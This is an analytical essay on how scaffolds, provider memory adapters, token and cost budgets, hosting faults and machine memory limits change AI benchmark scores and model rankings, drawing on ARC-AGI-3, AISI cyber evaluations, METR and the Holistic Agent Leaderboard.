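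Each developer designs its own memory features, so no single adapter suits every model. Comparing two models in their own adapters therefore also compares those features. A developer with a better compaction method could beat a rival whose underlying model is just as good. If a developer offers no such features, perhaps because it publishes open weights and leaves hosting to others, the adapter has nothing to use.

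These objections matter more for ranking models than for estimating what one model can do. Astra did complete games it had not seen before, even if it relied on private memory. The adapter score is therefore a better guide than the Standard score to what a user of OpenAI's API could achieve. It is weaker evidence that one developer's model is better than another's, because the memory systems differ and the evaluator can't examine them.

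An evaluator could partly avoid this problem by giving every model the same external memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a scaffold that writes the history to a log outside the conversation, so the agent can retrieve only the parts it needs. PRO-LONG, the research behind this design, reports 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised scaffolds with similar scores. The evaluator can read such a log, which doesn't depend on a developer's private format. A shared log would still favour models that are good at searching files, and it wouldn't restore private reasoning that a model never wrote down.

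ARC Prize also ran Astra in a PRO-LONG scaffold that let it execute code, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize cautions that this setup tests the model and its tools together, under conditions its human players didn't have. It now reports results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter and has promised to label them.

### Which model led in November?

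The choice of scaffold mattered in ranking two new models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which were 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% in the adapter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the Standard harness (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

Comparing GPT-6.2's 100% with Fable's 79% would repeat the mistake that TNW corrected. A fair comparison needs an adapter score for Fable, and ARC Prize seems to have published one. Its *Results* page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, well above the 79% it scored in the Standard harness. The page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the scaffold, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that scores come from either the Standard harness or the Provider Adapter. GPT-6's score on the results page, 99.95%,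 also matches the adapter result. Fable's 97.72% is therefore very probably an adapter score, and the same is probably true of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%) and Gemini 4 Argon (97.46%).

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% (scaffold inferred) |
| Gap (GPT − Claude) | −8.7 | +2.3 |

Fable leads in the first column and GPT-6.2 leads in the second. The interaction is 11 points, and rescaling the scores couldn't remove it because the models' order reverses between the columns.

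But neither lead is secure. The semi-private set had 55 games when ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, and ARC Prize uses a single run. If the set is still that size, the usual formula gives a standard error of 6 to 8 points for the gap in the Standard harness, depending on how closely the two models' scores track each other across games. Fable's lead would then be 1.1 to 1.5 standard errors. Partial credit makes the true standard error somewhat smaller, so the evidence for Fable's lead may be stronger. In the adapter, GPT-6.2's lead is about one standard error, and it can't grow because the maximum score is 100%.

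The adapter may have erased Fable's lead rather than reversed the ranking. With their developers' memory features, both models nearly complete the benchmark, so it does little to distinguish them. The Standard harness still distinguishes them, but partly by how well they cope with a restriction that customers don't have to accept. Fable's 8.7-point lead would therefore be of little help to someone choosing a model to use through its developer's API.

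The results also lack Standard scores to compare with the Gemini models' 99.09% and 97.46%, so they don't show whether the adapter helped those models more or less than it helped their rivals.

### Outside scaffolds on the public games

While OpenAI and ARC Prize were discussing memory, other teams were building more elaborate scaffolds. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called Schema. The model writes the rules of each game as a program, compares the program's predictions with what happened, and revises the program when they disagree. It then uses the program to plan its moves. The theory about the key would become code that the model could run, so losing the original reasoning would matter less.

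| Scaffold | Model | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Public |
| OpenAI's setup with both settings on | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Public |
| Schema | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.35% | Public |
| Schema | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 98.98% | Public |
| ARC Prize's official setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Semi-private |
| ARC Prize's official setup | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Semi-private |
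| ARC Prize's official setup | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Semi-private |

The Schema scaffold raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 95.35% on the same public games, a much larger gain than the two API settings produced. With Schema, the OpenAI and Anthropic results are less than four points apart, about the value of one game in a set of 25. A scaffold that brings both companies' models near the maximum score leaves little room to rank them.

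The Schema scores are somewhat too high to represent one run of one model. For Claude, Zeng and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 first, then used the stronger Fable 5 to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. They did the same for Sol, using a higher reasoning setting for the reruns. Keeping the higher score can raise the results even if the second attempts are no better on average. The reruns are unlikely to explain more than a small part of an 82-point gain.

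Nvidia's researchers also scored far above the official results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which collects scores from outside teams, lists their general-purpose agent NOOA at 85.1% on the public games. NOOA builds reusable helper programs and saves what it learns in memory or in files. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a scaffold from Nvidia. The 30.2% is a semi-private score, but TNW doesn't specify the tasks for the later result. They were probably the public games, because outside teams don't normally have access to the others. If so, the two results differ in tasks as well as scaffold.

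It is also unclear what a scaffold contributes to a high score on public games, because its makers can play the games and build in what they learn. ARC Prize demonstrated this with its own entry, the "Human Intelligence Harness", a scaffold that deliberately included as much human insight as possible and scored 95.3%. Memory and code tools alone don't guarantee a high score. OpenClaw, a general agent scaffold that ARC Prize adapted to play the games with both, scored 5.2%.

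Chollet's rule allows retained reasoning and compaction, but it would probably exclude Schema from the official comparison because of its design. That distinction is reasonable for a benchmark of general intelligence, but it matters less for estimating what a determined user could achieve, because such a user could spend weeks on a scaffold for one kind of task. Schema's performance suggests that Sol's official 7.8% was far below what such a user could get from the model, though how far depends on how well the scaffold works on games its makers haven't seen.

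### Other effects of the API

The choice of API can also change scores on more ordinary tasks. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through MiniMax's own API than through the standard Chat Completions format. OpenAI reports that its Responses API improves results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. Anthropic's version of the Chat Completions format supports only some of the features in its main API.

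Using the common format for every model would therefore treat them identically in a narrow sense, but it would probably lower some models' scores much more than others'. The MiniMax and OpenAI figures come from different benchmarks, so the gap between them doesn't show the size of the bias. They also come from companies with an interest in evaluators using their preferred APIs. Epoch AI doesn't break down the MiniMax difference by cause, and lost reasoning is only one possibility.

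As with the editing tools, an evaluator can check for this problem by running each model on the same tasks with and without its earlier reasoning. Adding features only for the developer that complained would create a new inequality.

### Faults at hosting companies

Open-weight models bring a further difficulty because many companies can host them. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. Scores differed between hosts for every model it tested.

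Many of the differences came from faults unrelated to the science questions. Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived, and others returned empty or incomplete answers. Several cut answers off below the length they advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for some of its answers on this test, and a few hosts set limits too low to run it properly. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. It normally tries to remove such errors before publishing a score, so the experiment shows what can happen to a less careful evaluator.

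The faults affected new models most. Hosts served GLM-4.6, then a recent release from Z.ai, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Epoch AI says this fits a wider pattern in which hosts gradually fix bugs after a model comes out. But evaluators want to publish results soon after release, when the faults are most common.

This puts developers of open models at a disadvantage even when the scaffold is neutral. A closed model's developer usually controls the servers that run it and has a strong reason to fix them quickly, but an open model's developer may lose points because of another company's mistake. If evaluators don't catch these errors, new open models will appear further behind closed ones than they are, which could mislead defenders about the gap in cyber ability.

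Most developers offer their own API, which evaluators can use as a reference. Epoch AI warns that these APIs often have weaker data security guarantees than other hosts, so evaluators may not want to send them secret test questions. Evaluators could instead run a public benchmark through both the developer's API and the intended host, and use the host for the secret questions only if the scores agree. This takes extra time and money for each new open model, so an evaluator in a hurry might skip it.

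## Limits on tokens, time and computing resources

An evaluator has to decide when to stop a model, and usually does so by setting a token budget. Two models with the same budget can still have very different chances of finishing a task, because a token is not a fixed amount of text, money, time or work.

### What a token budget counts

Each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one model's tokenizer turns a log file into 100,000 tokens and another's turns it into 120,000, the second model uses 20% more tokens from its budget to read the same file. Models also differ in how much they write. One may reason at length before each command, while another tries commands and learns from the errors.

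In an agent loop the cost of writing more builds up, because the scaffold sends the whole record back at every step. If each step adds *d* tokens to the record, the model processes *d* tokens at the first step, 2*d* at the second, and so on. After *n* steps the total is

*d* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

With *d* = 2,000, a run of 100 steps uses 10.1 million tokens, although the final record is 200,000 tokens long. Most of the record stays the same from one step to the next, so developers keep a processed copy, called a cache, on their servers and usually charge much less for tokens read from it. Here, 9.9 million of the 10.1 million tokens could come from the cache.

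Whether cached tokens count towards the limit affects some models more than others. Suppose the limit is 2.5 million tokens and counts both new tokens and the cached tokens reread at each step. A model that adds 2,000 tokens per step gets 49 steps, and a more concise model that adds 1,000 gets 70, about 40% more. If the limit counts only new tokens, they get 1,250 and 2,500 steps, so the more concise model gets twice as many.

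For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI lets a model use up to 2 million uncached tokens, including its reasoning, and read up to 20 million from the cache. In the example, the model that adds 2,000 tokens per step would reach the cached limit after about 140 steps, with most of its uncached allowance left. Epoch AI checks the totals after each turn, and a model that has exceeded either limit has to submit its work as it stands. Epoch AI's standard scaffold shows the model its remaining budget after every turn, while models in Claude Code or Codex get a tool for looking it up. Models have reached these limits only in unusual cases, such as when stuck in a loop, so differences in token counting should rarely affect the scores.

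Token-counting errors can also make equal limits unequal. In February 2026, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had miscounted the reasoning tokens of Google's models. It did not expect existing scores to change, because the bug had not affected any model it had already evaluated. A similar bug could matter a lot under a tight limit. If the count left out some of a Gemini model's reasoning tokens, that model could reason for longer than its rivals on the same nominal budget.

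### AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens

AISI uses a much tighter limit, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, to measure time horizons in cyber security. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system, for example by working out how a program operates or by breaking into a website. With this limit and a simple scaffold, AISI reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

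AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two reasons for the limit. Keeping it constant makes results comparable over time, and without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit and the simple scaffold both cause its results to understate what models can do.

The limit also affected a comparison between two companies' models. Six of the tasks take a human expert eight hours or more. With 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt but was less reliable on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time too, so its earlier failures on that task were due to the limit rather than a lack of ability.

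The capped result is still valid. Mythos Preview probably needed fewer tokens for that task, which is an advantage to anyone paying for them. But someone who wants to know whether an attacker could use GPT-5.5 for such a task should look at the uncapped result, since a determined attacker can easily afford more than 2.5 million tokens.

### What happened when AISI raised the limit

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described an experiment with the security company Irregular. Each organisation ran some of its private tasks on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method.

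Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The average run at AISI's limit cost about $10, and no run cost more than $60.

Later in 2026, AISI estimated in *More compute, more capability* that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the time horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one recent model with a shorter horizon, the same increase in tokens raised it from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

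The larger budget widens the gap between these two results from 1 hour 20 minutes to 10 hours. The ratio between them rises only from 3 to 3.5, because the extra tokens multiply both horizons by six or seven. Across all the leading models released over the past year, however, newer models gained proportionally more from the larger budget than older ones did. AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so in the time the horizon takes to double at the lower budget, it roughly triples at the higher one.

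The 14-hour figure is rough, though the large increase is more certain. When AISI published its capped results, its longest task took 12 hours, so the estimate probably exceeds the length of any task the models attempted. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and AISI had timed few human experts on those.

A fixed token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed with the time a person would take. The number of tokens rose with task length to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. One-minute tasks typically needed thousands of tokens, and one-hour tasks needed millions. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. For example, Mythos Preview used no more than 2.5 million tokens to solve tasks that would take a person more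 than eight hours.

A low limit can therefore favour whichever company's model is older. If one company released its best model in April and its competitor released one the previous November, the newer model's lead would probably look smaller on a tight token budget than on a larger one. AISI warns that scores from restricted budgets can make comparisons between models unequal.

### Do Anthropic's or OpenAI's models gain more?

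If success rises by a steady number of points with each doubling of the budget, the gap between two models at budget *b* is

gap(*b*) = gap(*b*₀) + [*s*(A) − *s*(B)] × log₂(*b*/*b*₀)

where *b*₀ is the original budget and *s* is the number of points a model gains per doubling. Suppose A leads B by 50% to 45% with 2.5 million tokens, but A gains 4 points per doubling and B gains 6. The curves cross at about 14 million tokens, and at 50 million B leads by almost 4 points. An evaluator who tested at only one budget would have no sign that the order depended on it.

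McFadyen and colleagues measured such curves for three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six ran in the same ReAct scaffold on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. The table compares the typical budget in published tests (the top of the range where practice varies) with the larger budget in this study.

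| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

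On the first two benchmarks, the gains differed widely between models, with a reported spread of 10 to 11 points around the average, so changing the budget could easily reorder models with similar scores. However, FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems, so its average gain amounts to between one and two problems. On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least doubling the budget would hardly affect a ranking.

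McFadyen and colleagues also recorded which models' scores were still rising at the token limit, defined as a gain of at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam with feedback, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were still improving at 5 million tokens, while Opus 4.5 and all three GPT models had levelled off, so a higher limit would probably help Opus 4.6 against GPT-5.4. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still improving both with and without feedback, but Opus 4.6 was improving only with feedback and Opus 4.5 only without it. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench.

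Neither company's models consistently benefit more from a larger budget, but newer models generally do. The study also drew on AISI's results for ten models from the two companies on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In these results, the rank correlation between a model's release date and its gain from each tenfold increase in tokens was 0.94 out of a possible 1. McFadyen and colleagues plot each model's curve but analyse differences between generations, not companies. They don't test whether any Anthropic model overtakes an OpenAI model, or the reverse, by more than chance would explain.

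Some settings could not be identical even in this carefully matched experiment. The Anthropic models ran with reasoning effort set to "xhigh" and the OpenAI models with "high". Each company defines its own scale, so using the same word would not have guaranteed the same amount of reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues did cap reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call for both sets of models. They also triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens for every model to suit the smallest context window, so models with larger windows had to work from a summary sooner than they needed to.

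Evaluators who give every model the same token budget must also decide how to divide it. They can use all the tokens on one long attempt, or split them among ten short attempts and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. On TerminalBench, splitting the full budget among ten attempts raised the average score from 65.7% to 72.0%. Newer models benefited less, and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Splitting an equal budget would therefore tend to favour older models.

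### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so under a lower limit, every company's model would have tied at zero complete attacks.

AISI found that, with larger budgets, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. This lead of 30 percentage points has a standard error of about 21, so it could well be due to chance. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI uses up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and thinks performance would probably still improve beyond that, especially for recent models.

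AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results from a harder range with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. Both models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was monitoring the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

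Twelve successes out of twelve imply a success rate of at least about 78%, with 95% confidence, but only under those conditions. The result also can't be used to rank OpenAI against its competitors, because all three models are OpenAI's. AISI expects to test other companies' models.

AISI does not appear to have published any comparison of its cyber scaffold with rivals such as Claude Code or Codex. In the experiment with Irregular, AISI acknowledged that it could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. It is therefore unknown whether the simple scaffold lowers the scores of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on cyber tasks by the same number of points. METR found little difference between scaffolds on software tasks, but it used different tasks and budgets.

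### METR's unequal budgets

METR doesn't give every model the same token budget. In its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), GPT-5 had twice as many tokens per attempt as Opus 4.5. In an earlier evaluation, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 32 million, four times as many as Opus 4.5.

METR's rule is that each model should have a sufficient token budget, which it checks after the runs using the curves of time horizon against tokens described earlier. If both models' curves flatten before the models reach their limits, it doesn't matter that one limit is twice the other. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, so most of its 32 million made little difference. Quadrupling the budget of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code also had almost no effect.

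METR warns that comparing the absolute number of tokens different models use can be misleading, because their APIs and scaffolds differ. Some of these curves also jump at the end, when the scaffold reminds a model that its tokens are running out and it should submit. A model that had finished its work but kept checking it until the reminder would appear to need its whole token budget.

The fairest way to compare what models can do is probably to give each one enough resources for its score to level off, but this works only if that happens within the evaluator's budget. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. If an evaluator stops there, one model may be close to its best while another could still improve a lot.

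The rule also leaves room for judgement, since an evaluator might look harder for signs of a shortage in one company's model than in another's. A fixed test would help, such as doubling each model's budget until a further doubling raises its score by less than one point. AISI is developing something similar, which it calls a "minimum informative budget", by checking whether more tokens still allow a model to solve harder tasks.

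### Equal tokens, equal cost or equal time

An evaluator who can't give every model enough tokens, time or compute has to choose what to equalise. In an invented example, model A costs $1 per million tokens and processes 10 million tokens an hour, while model B costs $0.40 per million and processes 5 million an hour. With 10 million tokens, A solves 60% of the tasks and B solves 56%, and each doubling of the token budget adds 5 percentage points to either score.

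| Rule | Tokens for A | Tokens for B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens (10 million) | 10 million | 10 million | 60 | 56 |
| Equal cost ($10) | 10 million | 25 million | 60 | 62.6 |
| Equal time (1 hour) | 10 million | 5 million | 60 | 51 |

Model A scores 4 points higher than model B with equal tokens and 9 points higher with equal time, but B scores higher at equal cost. The ranking changes even though both models gain the same amount from extra tokens.

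Giving each model the same number of tokens is the easiest rule to reproduce, because a token count doesn't change when a developer cuts its prices or a server slows down. It suits an evaluator who wants to track progress over several years, as AISI does. But how much text each model can use within the limit depends on its tokenizer and on how cached text is counted, and a token count alone means little to a customer or an attacker.

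Cost is closer to what those people care about. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In the example, with 10 million tokens per attempt, each success costs about $16.70 with A and $7.10 with B, so B would be the better choice for someone who can afford to retry. The cost per success is high when the token budget is too small for many attempts to succeed, falls as more of them finish, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already failed.

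However, prices are commercial decisions, so a company could move its model up a cost-based ranking by selling access at a loss. Hosts may also charge different prices for the same open-weight model. An evaluator would have to publish the prices it used and their date, and perhaps recalculate the ranking when prices change.

Time matters when an attacker has to finish before defenders notice, or when a programmer is waiting for the result. But speed depends heavily on the servers. METR sets a time limit on its runs but doesn't publish how long agents take, because running times vary with the setup and the company hosting the model. A time limit could therefore penalise an open-weight model for a slow host. Terminal-Bench still sets one for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours.

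Other tests limit the number of turns. On SWE-Bench Pro, published limits range from 50 to 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate at 473,000 to 16 million tokens. A turn limit favours models that do more in each turn, for example by combining several commands into one.

Readers often can't tell which of these limits applied to a published score. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources, including developers' reports, leaderboards and papers, and found that 42 gave no token limit, 47 no time limit and 57 no cost limit. If two companies publish scores on the same benchmark without this information, different budgets may explain part of any gap between the scores.

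An evaluator can avoid choosing a single limit by giving every model a large budget and recording the tokens, cost and time at which each attempt succeeds. Readers can then work out the ranking under whichever limit matters to them. Each model needs only one set of long runs, although the recorded times would depend on how fast the servers were that day. The results may also differ from those of separate tests with smaller limits, because a model that knows it has few tokens left may work differently.

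### Memory on the test machine

The computer an agent works on also has limits. Segato's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic varied these limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 while keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic had first treated these amounts as strict maximums, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The benchmark's official leaderboard uses a system that allows such spikes.

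Anthropic then tried six settings, from the strict maximum to no maximum at all.

| Resources allowed | Runs with infrastructure errors | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No maximum | 0.5% | 6 points higher than with strict enforcement |

Extra memory, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Above three times, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The extra memory also let the model use methods that were otherwise impossible, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests.

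A strict memory limit could affect one developer's model more than another's, because models approach the same problem in different ways. When asked to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, some models begin by installing a standard collection of data-science packages. Under a strict limit, this uses up the memory before they start on the problem. A model that writes the mathematics itself, using only Python's built-in tools, avoids this. Both approaches can work with plenty of memory, so a strict limit would favour the second model even if both ran on identical machines.

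Segato reports that memory limits affected several Claude models in the same direction but by different amounts. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models, so it is unclear whether memory limits have changed the ranking of any two rival developers' models. The effect is also smaller on some benchmarks. Allowing five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each.

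*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that scores from single runs on SWE-bench Verified vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points when nothing in the setup changes. The largest memory effect is about the same size as the top of that range. Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation but not the effect of a memory limit, which affects every run in the same direction.

Segato recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher maximum, set close enough together that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a maximum of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Until evaluators document and match such settings, Segato advises treating leads of less than 3 points sceptically. Pass rates may also depend on the time of day. Anthropic has noticed them fluctuate, probably because its API responds more slowly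 when traffic is heavy. It has not measured that effect, but an evaluator could guard against it by spreading each model's runs over several days.

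## How often a change of scaffold changes the ranking

The experiments on loops, tools, memory and budgets show that a new setup can reverse the ranking of two models. They don't show how often this happens, partly because people are more likely to publicise a surprising reversal than an unchanged ranking. Studies that run several models in several scaffolds give a better idea, although most were designed to measure something else.

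### Comparing two rankings

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. Suppose an evaluator runs four models in two scaffolds.

| Model | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 74 |
| B | 78 | 79 |
| C | 60 | 55 |
| D | 40 | 30 |

Four models make six pairs. Five pairs keep their order, and one pair (A and B) swaps. Kendall's *τ* is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total:

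*τ* = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67

Kendall's *τ* is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if half the pairs change order. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (*τ* + 1)/2, which is 5/6 here.

Spearman's coefficient uses the change in each model's rank, *d*. With *n* models and no ties, it is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

Both measures would be the same if C and D had swapped instead, though someone looking for the best model would care much more about a swap between A and B. Adding weaker models also raises the correlation without making the top of the ranking clearer. If the top two of ten models swap and the rest keep their order, *τ* is 0.96.

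### A short test can predict a long one

A high rank correlation doesn't always mean that models keep their order in a new scaffold. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) analysed results from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. According to Starace's summary, rank order remained stable while absolute scores became harder to predict. But Ndzomga ranked combinations of a model and a scaffold, and asked whether a test with fewer tasks could replace the full benchmark.

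In the most relevant test, Ndzomga set aside all the results from one scaffold and used the rest to choose a smaller set of tasks. He then used scores on those tasks to predict the full scores of the combinations of model and scaffold he had set aside. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions explained 65% of the variation in full scores, compared with 90% when he set aside one combination at a time. Spearman's rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. Kendall's *τ* was 0.80, so the smaller set of tasks put about 90% of pairs in the right order.

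The short and full tests use the same scaffold for each combination. If model A leads with one scaffold and model B with another, a good short test will reproduce that reversal, and the correlation between the short and full tests will be high. The result helps save money, but it doesn't show that A and B keep their order when the scaffold changes.

Ndzomga also offers a theoretical reason to expect stable rankings. Suppose a model's score in a new scaffold is roughly

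*a* × (old score) + *c* + *u*(*m*)

where *a* is positive and *a* and *c* are the same for every model. The order can change only if the *u* terms, which differ between models, outweigh the original gap. Ndzomga argues that it is hard to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one, even if the scaffold suits the weak model. He adds that scaffolds designed around one company's models may be a minority, and that his data can't separate these two explanations. To test the argument, one has to compare the same models in different scaffolds.

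### Which models swap on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard?

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, provide the scores for such a comparison. They ran 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. On several benchmarks, many of the models ran in two scaffolds. These three pairs changed places:

| Benchmark and scaffold | OpenAI model | Anthropic model | OpenAI's lead |
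|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web, SeeAct | o3: 39.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high reasoning): 30.3 | +8.7 |
| Online Mind2Web, Browser-Use | o3: 29.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high reasoning): 39.3 | −10.3 |
| Online Mind2Web, SeeAct | GPT-5: 42.3 | Claude Sonnet 4: 36.7 | +5.6 |
| Online Mind2Web, Browser-Use | GPT-5: 32.0 | Claude Sonnet 4: 40.0 | −8.0 |
| GAIA, Open Deep Research | GPT-4.1: 50.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high reasoning): 35.8 | +14.5 |
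| GAIA, HAL Generalist | GPT-4.1: 49.7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high reasoning): 64.2 | −14.5 |

Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks on live websites, and this version of GAIA has 165 questions. By the usual formula for pass rates, both leads in the o3 and GPT-4.1 comparisons are more than two standard errors from zero, even if the models' results on individual tasks are uncorrelated. The swap between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 is significant only if their results have a correlation of at least about 0.5.

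Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better in Browser-Use, which controls a browser through automation software, and OpenAI's do better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Their scores mostly support this. All four Claude entries scored 3 to 10 points higher in Browser-Use than in SeeAct, while four of the five OpenAI entries scored 10 to 13 points lower. The fifth, GPT-4.1, scored 6 points higher and is the only OpenAI entry that isn't a reasoning model. The lower scores may therefore come from how OpenAI's reasoning models work with Browser-Use, not from something common to all the company's models.

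Kendall's *τ* between the rankings in the two scaffolds is only 0.07 for the ten entries that ran in both, so the order in one is almost no help in predicting the order in the other. This fits the very low reliability that Hardy and colleagues estimated for model rankings on the same benchmark.

Other benchmarks on the leaderboard give more stable results. The next table covers every pair of Anthropic and OpenAI entries that ran in both scaffolds. Different reasoning settings count as separate entries. The table leaves out SciCode, where every score is below 10%.

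| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs | Pairs that swap | Swaps with both leads significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| GAIA | 165 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 28 | 5 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 90 | 33 | 3 |

More than a third of the model pairs swap order when the scaffold changes, but only three of those swaps are clearly larger than chance would explain. That number rises to nine if we assume a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same tasks. The true number could be higher still, because three of the benchmarks are too small to detect most swaps.

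The counts are rough for other reasons too. Many pairs share a model, so they aren't independent. Most entries had a single run because repeats cost too much, and the leaderboard lists the best run where there were several. Technical faults may also explain some swaps. In the HAL Generalist scaffold, Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% on GAIA with high reasoning and 30.3% without it. A gap that large between two settings of one model looks suspicious, and the lower score accounts for three of the eight GAIA swaps.

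### A large bias without many reversals

SWE-bench Verified Mini has the fewest swaps in the table, but the scaffold still greatly affected the gaps between companies' scores. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its low reasoning setting, tied with Claude Opus 4.1 at 54% in SWE-agent. In the HAL Generalist scaffold, o4-mini scored 6% and Opus 42%.

The other models followed the same pattern. Moving from SWE-agent to the generalist scaffold lowered the OpenAI entries' scores by 34 to 48 points and the Anthropic entries' scores by 8 to 30. The ranking hardly changed, but only because most Anthropic entries were already level with or ahead of the OpenAI entries in SWE-agent.

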